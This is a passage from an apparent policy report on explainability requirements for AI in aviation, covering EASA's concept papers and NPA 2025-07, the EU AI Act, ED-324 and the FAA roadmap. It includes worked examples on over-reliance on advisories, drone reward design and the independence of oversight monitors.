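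Researchers call accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Agreeing more often with a system is therefore not necessarily an improvement.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives evidence of this problem from outside aviation. The AI advice in the experiment was correct in 75% of trials. One group received only the overall advice. Another also received separate advice for each type of input, together with explanations:

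| | Overall advice only | Separate advice and explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode incorrect advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Acted appropriately overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

Participants followed both correct and incorrect advice more often and became no better at recognising errors. The overall result improved only because most of the advice was correct. The richer display combined two changes, so the explanations may not account for the whole effect.

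Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful each mistake is. With advice that is 75% correct, the richer display does more good than harm only if accepting wrong advice is less than about 3.4 times as bad as rejecting correct advice. If the advice were 99% correct and people behaved the same way, the limit would be about 113. In air traffic control, rejecting a safe advisory often does little harm because the controller can use another solution, but accepting an unsafe one could lead to a collision, so the true ratio could exceed 113.

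EASA partly answers this objection by describing explainability as one of several contributors to trust, alongside the user's experience, the maturity and predictability of the system, and the assurance behind it. EASA also notes that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not increase trust. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) supports this broader view, finding that controllers continually assess colleagues and institutions as well as tools. It recommends training on the strengths and limits of AI systems.

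The guidance on detail is harder to defend. Under EXP-13, EASA suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detailed explanations, but these users may also be the least likely to notice a wrong advisory. The applicant could safely leave out some of the reasons for an advisory, but should keep the facts these users need to check it.

The display could also give a reason for doubt. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing people why the AI might be wrong when their trust is high, and cites earlier studies in which such counter-explanations reduced over-reliance. For Alfa's turn, the line "Assumes Echo stays level" would point the controller to the mistake. Confidence figures may help too. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), another study outside aviation, they significantly improved how well people matched their reliance to the quality of the advice, whereas written explanations did not.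 But a confidence figure would not help with Echo if the model calculated it from the same outdated altitude.

To meet EXP-12, an applicant should therefore test whether controllers reject unsafe advisories, as well as whether they like the explanations. Researchers would need about 530 independent responses to unsafe advisories for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct rejections from 43.8% to 35.4%. ARTIMATION's 21 participants would have had to respond to about 25 unsafe advisories each per display, and they would soon have started to expect errors. Air traffic control providers could instead add one unsafe advisory per display to each controller's regular simulator training and pool the results from about 530 controllers.

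## Draft European specifications, industry standards and the FAA

EASA's objectives on explanations are only guidance, so an air traffic control provider that never tested whether its controllers reject unsafe advisories would not legally breach them. EASA is now turning the guidance into rules under rulemaking task RMT.0742. Industry committees are writing a technical standard, and the FAA is following its own plan.

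Some applicants already have to meet requirements based on the guidance. EASA reports that it applies its first two AI concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which an authority adopts when existing specifications do not adequately cover a product. The UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* is a special condition that refers to EASA's framework, including explainability. The CAA considers the current specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for machine learning.

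### What the AI Act requires of aviation

The legal basis for the new rules is the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 sets requirements for high-risk systems on subjects such as data, record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. These requirements mostly apply to aviation indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation regulation so that lawmakers must take them into account when writing rules for AI safety components in airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft.

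The Act covers some of what EASA calls "global" and "local" explainability, though it does not use those terms. Article 13 requires that the organisation using a system can interpret its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations. The manufacturer's technical documentation must also describe the system's general logic. A controller who received the advisory to turn Alfa left would therefore have to be able to interpret it and know that the system does not account for clearances given only by radio.

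None of this clearly requires a developer to find out what a network has learned. A description of the overshoot model's general logic could list its layers and training objective without revealing that the model relies on the nearest airport. EASA's objectives EXP-01 to EXP-03 go further by requiring the applicant to identify what engineers and authorities need to know and to choose methods that provide it.

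David Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides from EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, links the agency's ethics objectives to four articles of the Act, including Articles 13 and 14. The slides also show EASA moving over-reliance from ethics to human factors. That would put over-reliance in the same part of the guidance as explanations for users, which can cause it.

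The Act has changed since EASA began this work. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) concerns the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends both the Act and the main aviation regulation and postpones the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Parliament finished its first reading in June 2026.

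### The proposal of November 2025

*Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for RMT.0742, divides EASA's rulemaking into four subtasks. The first two cover a general framework and ways of complying with it. The third adapts the rules for the domains named in Article 108, and the fourth does the same for other domains, such as aerodromes. EASA bases all four on Issue 02 of the concept paper.

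On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains the general framework. EASA intends the framework to support AI in the Article 108 domains first and possibly in the rest of aviation later. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and both supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in data without labels. The proposal's guidance addresses AI assurance, human factors and ethics. In Issue 02, AI assurance includes both learning assurance and explanations for engineers.

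Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability among the main elements of the framework, but neither EASA's summary of the NPA nor its conference paper of September 2026 mentions the distinction between global and local explanations. The draft may well keep that distinction in some form, since EASA based the work on Issue 02, but this is unconfirmed.

Its force would depend on where EASA put it. The full title, which the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) gives, names three kinds of text. Suppose one of them contained the sentence "State whether each explainability requirement concerns the whole model or one output":

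| Where the sentence appears | What it would mean for the developer of the overshoot model |
| --- | --- |
| Detailed specifications | The developer has to make the distinction once a regulation or the approval of the product makes the specification binding |
| Acceptable means of compliance | The developer can follow the sentence, or propose another way of meeting the specification |
| Guidance material | The developer can use the sentence to understand the specification, but does not have to follow it |

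If the distinction remained only in guidance material, a developer could therefore ignore it and offer a ranking of inputs as the explanation for a single warning. An assessor who objected would have to rely on a more general specification, such as one requiring explanations to be relevant.

The conference paper suggests that EASA now describes explainability as information that helps users, organisations and authorities understand a system's "intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs". The first three concern the whole system, while outputs can be single results. But a user can understand what an output means without knowing how the model arrived at it. A list of limitations and a clear display might therefore satisfy this description, although they would fall short of Issue 02's definition of explainability.

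The same paper suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants. The questions about the human role cover explanations, alerts and training, while those about AI assurance cover data, performance, generalisation and robustness but do not mention explanations. The paper is a four-page summary for authorities in Asia and the Pacific, so it is weak evidence of what the NPA requires. Still, an authority that asked only these questions could approve the runway network without asking whether it relies on the scenery.

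### What Proposed Issue 03 adds

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. EASA describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. It covers reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which Issue 02 did not.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, reports that EASA still separates operational explainability from development explainability and has brought large language models into the scope of the guidance. It does not mention global and local explanations, so their place in Proposed Issue 03 is also unconfirmed.

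The new techniques would make the distinction harder to apply. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and learns to prefer those that earn a high reward. Suppose engineers train a delivery drone to choose between landing and flying home. A successful landing earns 1 point, hitting an obstacle costs 100 points, and flying home earns 0.3 points. If p is the probability of an obstacle, the expected reward for landing is

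(1 − p) − 100p = 1 − 101p

The drone should fly home when this falls below 0.3, which happens when p exceeds about 0.7%. A local explanation for one decision might be that the risk of an obstacle was 1%. This explains very little unless the reader also knows the limit, which depends on the rewards. If the penalty for hitting an obstacle were only 10 points, the limit would be about 6.4%, and the drone would land despite the 1% risk.

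A global explanation of this model therefore has to include the rewards. Learning assurance has to cover the simulator and also the rewards, because a model can learn a badly chosen reward perfectly.

Symbolic AI draws conclusions from an explicit store of facts and rules. For the drone, it might conclude that the pad is blocked because a camera detected a box and boxes block the pad. The chain of reasoning is a faithful local explanation, while the rules provide a global one. But if a neural network detected the box, the chain explains only the steps after the detection, and the applicant would still need to explain the detection itself.

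EASA also describes a Level 0 for AI that has no direct interaction with an end user and no link to decision-making. EUROCONTROL's climb-rate network meets only the first condition. Flow managers don't see its predictions, but they make decisions using the trajectories it affects, so the network should stay at Level 1 under EASA's wording. The blog post bases the boundary only on direct contact with a user, which would move the network to Level 0. The network's engineers would need the same explanations at either level.

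### Explaining an output when no user is present

EASA calls remote supervision Level 3A and operation without any person Level 3B, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. At Level 3A, the supervisor intervenes only when the system raises an alert. For Level 3B, EASA proposes that a separate oversight system could replace the human supervisor, an arrangement it calls delegated oversight. EASA intends both arrangements to satisfy the AI Act's requirement for human oversight.

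Waller lists detecting obstacles on a drone's delivery pad among current uses of AI. In a hypothetical Level 3A version, one supervisor is responsible for 20 drones, each of which raises an alert every two hours on average, so the supervisor receives ten alerts an hour. If each alert takes two minutes to resolve, the supervisor is busy a third of the time, and about one alert in three arrives while the supervisor is dealing with another. Showing the supervisor a picture with the suspected obstacle outlined might reduce the time to one minute, and then only about one alert in six would have to wait.

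Engineers can test whether the local explanation serves its purpose here. They could require the supervisor to identify the obstacle and choose a safe action within a minute, and include some alerts where the outlined object is only a shadow. As with conflict advisories, a display that made supervisors faster but worse at noticing errors could do more harm than good.

At Level 3B, the oversight system might compare the detected obstacle's position with a radar measurement, without needing a sentence or a coloured map. EASA's definition of explainability in Issue 02 concerns information for people, so it would be clearer to call this exchange "monitoring" and test it as such.

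The monitoring also has to be independent. Suppose the drone misses an obstacle on one landing in 10,000, and the oversight system misses 1% of those errors. If the two failures are independent, an undetected error occurs once in a million landings. But if a dirty lens causes half of the drone's errors and also keeps the oversight system from detecting them, an undetected error occurs about once in 20,000 landings.

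After an accident, an investigator could use a local explanation to find this shared cause. The recordings would need to include the image, the drone's output, the oversight system's response and the versions of both programs. Maintenance staff might need the explanation sooner, to decide whether to clean the lens before the next flight.

At Level 3B, a local explanation mainly helps people who examine an output later. It cannot prevent the original error because nobody is there to reject the output in time. The applicant needs stronger evidence about the whole system before approval, especially about rare conditions and failures that affect both the model and its monitor.

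### How critical the system may be

Issue 02 initially limits supervised learning in aircraft to levels C and D. It allows unsupervised learning only at level D, the lowest level with assurance requirements.

EASA's summaries of NPA 2025-07 do not give corresponding limits, and it is unconfirmed whether the draft keeps those in Issue 02. The blog post reports that Proposed Issue 03 strictly limits the use of off-the-shelf models and introduces the idea of net safety benefit, under which EASA could lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures or take the level below a set minimum, and a dedicated board within EASA would decide each case.

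A reduction to level C could bring functions that would normally require level B, such as the traffic detector, within the limit for supervised learning. This depends on EASA keeping that limit and applying the reduction before checking functions against it.

The detector's benefit would be difficult to show by counting accidents or near-collisions. Suppose small aircraft come dangerously close ten times per million flight hours without the detector and 6.5 times with it. A comparison would need about 10.6 million flight hours with the detector, and as many without it, to have an 80% chance of showing the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

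The blog post also mentions shadow operations, in which a system runs to collect data. For example, the detector could run during normal flights without showing its results to the pilot. Engineers could count how many aircraft it found before the pilot did, but they could not learn how pilots would react to its false alerts. They would need simulator tests for that, and how the system explained its alerts could affect the pilots' reactions.

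*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that researchers have shown a few applications, including a model that classifies runway signs, to be compatible with conventional assurance up to level C. Conventional verification is insufficient at higher levels. The paper, which studies collision avoidance, proposes combining a neural network with a table of corrections to address these limits for some functions.

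The method starts with a large table that contains the right advisory for every listed situation. Engineers train a network to reproduce the table, test it on every entry and store the correct advisory for each one it gets wrong. During flight, software checks these corrections first and uses the network only if none applies. The networks in the study reproduced at least 97% of the entries, so a table with a million entries would need at most 30,000 corrections.

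The resulting system agrees with the original table at every listed point, regardless of what the network relies on. An earlier version covered whole regions between points, but only for 304,000 boxes with fixed aircraft speeds. The newer version checks more situations, but only at the listed points, so inputs between them need separate treatment, such as rounding.

This design hardly needs an explanation of the network to show that its advisories match the table. An investigator might still want to know why the table recommended a turn, and could look at the calculation that produced the table. Runway images have no such table, so the method gives little support for allowing image networks at level A or B.

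### Requirement, means or option

SAE, an American standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, are writing the industry standard for AI in aviation together, so it has two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. A draft was in open consultation in 2025, according to the reference list of *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026). On 2 October 2026, EUROCAE still listed ED-324 as a draft and aimed to publish it on 31 December, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026). Workshop slides from ELISA (2026) also give the end of 2026 for publication.

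It is unconfirmed whether or how the unpublished standard addresses explainability. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes earlier work that mapped evidence for a collision-avoidance system, including performance measurements and formal verification, to the standard's learning assurance objectives. That system had a complete table of correct answers, so the example does not show what the standard will require for a camera-based system.

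EASA could accept ED-324 as one means of compliance, as it does ED-12C for conventional software. If the standard did not cover explanations, an applicant who met all its objectives might still have to provide separate evidence for EASA's explainability requirements.

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan for the agency's work and includes principles such as proceeding in small steps and using industry standards. It distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from models that continue to learn in service. It does not give applicants a set of explainability objectives comparable to EASA's.

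| Text | Legal force | Is explainability a requirement, a means or optional? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act | Binding law, but mostly indirect for aviation | Requirement to let users interpret outputs; no clear duty to explain what a network has learned |
| EASA's Issue 02 | Guidance, unless a special condition makes it binding | Both an objective and a means of supporting learning assurance; other ways of reducing risk where explanation is not possible |
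| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Part of the framework; exact force unconfirmed |
| Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Kept for users and developers; detailed wording unconfirmed |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft industry standard | Unconfirmed |
| FAA roadmap | Plan for the agency | No specific requirement for applicants |

The difference matters to companies that want approval from both the FAA and EASA, as Avidyne does for its traffic detector. If EASA required an explanation of missed aircraft and the FAA did not, the company might have to produce new evidence at the end of the project. Agreeing on the explanations with both authorities before collecting test data would be cheaper.

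The software that produces an explanation may also need assurance. EASA suggests that AI-based tools may not need separate qualification if people fully and independently verify their outputs. The same reasoning would apply to a program that calculates SHAP values, even if it contains no trained model. Engineers rely less on the program if they verify each explanation by rerunning the model with changed inputs. If a certification engineer accepts the program's ranking of the inputs without such a check, a programming error could hide a defect in the model.

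### Comments on the drafts

The UK CAA says critics typically call machine learning a "black box" because a model can be so complex that it looks impossible to verify. This criticism combines two problems, since engineers can verify a property of a model without being able to explain its outputs, and explaining an output doesn't verify that it is accurate. A useful comment on the NPA would therefore specify whether the missing evidence concerns verification or explanation.

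*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) criticises both the NPA and ED-324 for lacking a structural criterion for whether the document governing an AI system is complete. It argues in part that conventional assurance relies on the same input producing the same output, and that neural networks do not meet this condition. The claim about neural networks is wrong for most of the models EASA currently considers, because their parameters are fixed before service.

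The criticism about completeness is more useful. For explainability, an authority could require a table that combines three groups of people (developers, certification authorities and investigators), EASA's three goals for explanations, and the two things to be explained (the whole model and a single output). The applicant would have to enter a requirement for each of the 18 combinations or justify leaving it out. An assessor could then see, for example, that investigators had no way to examine a single missed warning. A full table could still contain poor requirements, so the assessor would also have to check that each one had a suitable test.

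AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the consultation on NPA 2025-07 would last three months, so it should have ended in February 2026. EASA usually publishes comments and its replies in a separate document when it finishes a rulemaking step, but it is unconfirmed whether it has done so for this NPA.

### The second proposal

The general framework still has to become part of the rules for each area of aviation. EASA told Halldale that a second NPA would connect the framework to existing regulations, and Unmanned Airspace reported that this NPA would follow in 2026. EASA's conference paper of September 2026 lists the first NPA and Proposed Issue 03 among recent work but does not mention a second NPA. Whether EASA has published one since is unconfirmed.

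EASA's terms of reference list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that the agency intends to amend. They cover areas including aircraft design, maintenance, drones and air traffic services, so the same general requirement may need different evidence in each. For a bearing estimator, maintenance rules could require that a mechanic can see which readings reduced an estimate. Rules for air traffic services could require that a controller can check an advisory against the traffic before acting on it.

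The list also includes the licensing rules for pilots and controllers. EASA expects users to learn in training how an AI system usually behaves, which is a form of global explanation. If the second proposal changed the equipment rules but not the training rules, a manufacturer could document that its system never considers small changes to several aircraft at once, but controllers might not learn about it.
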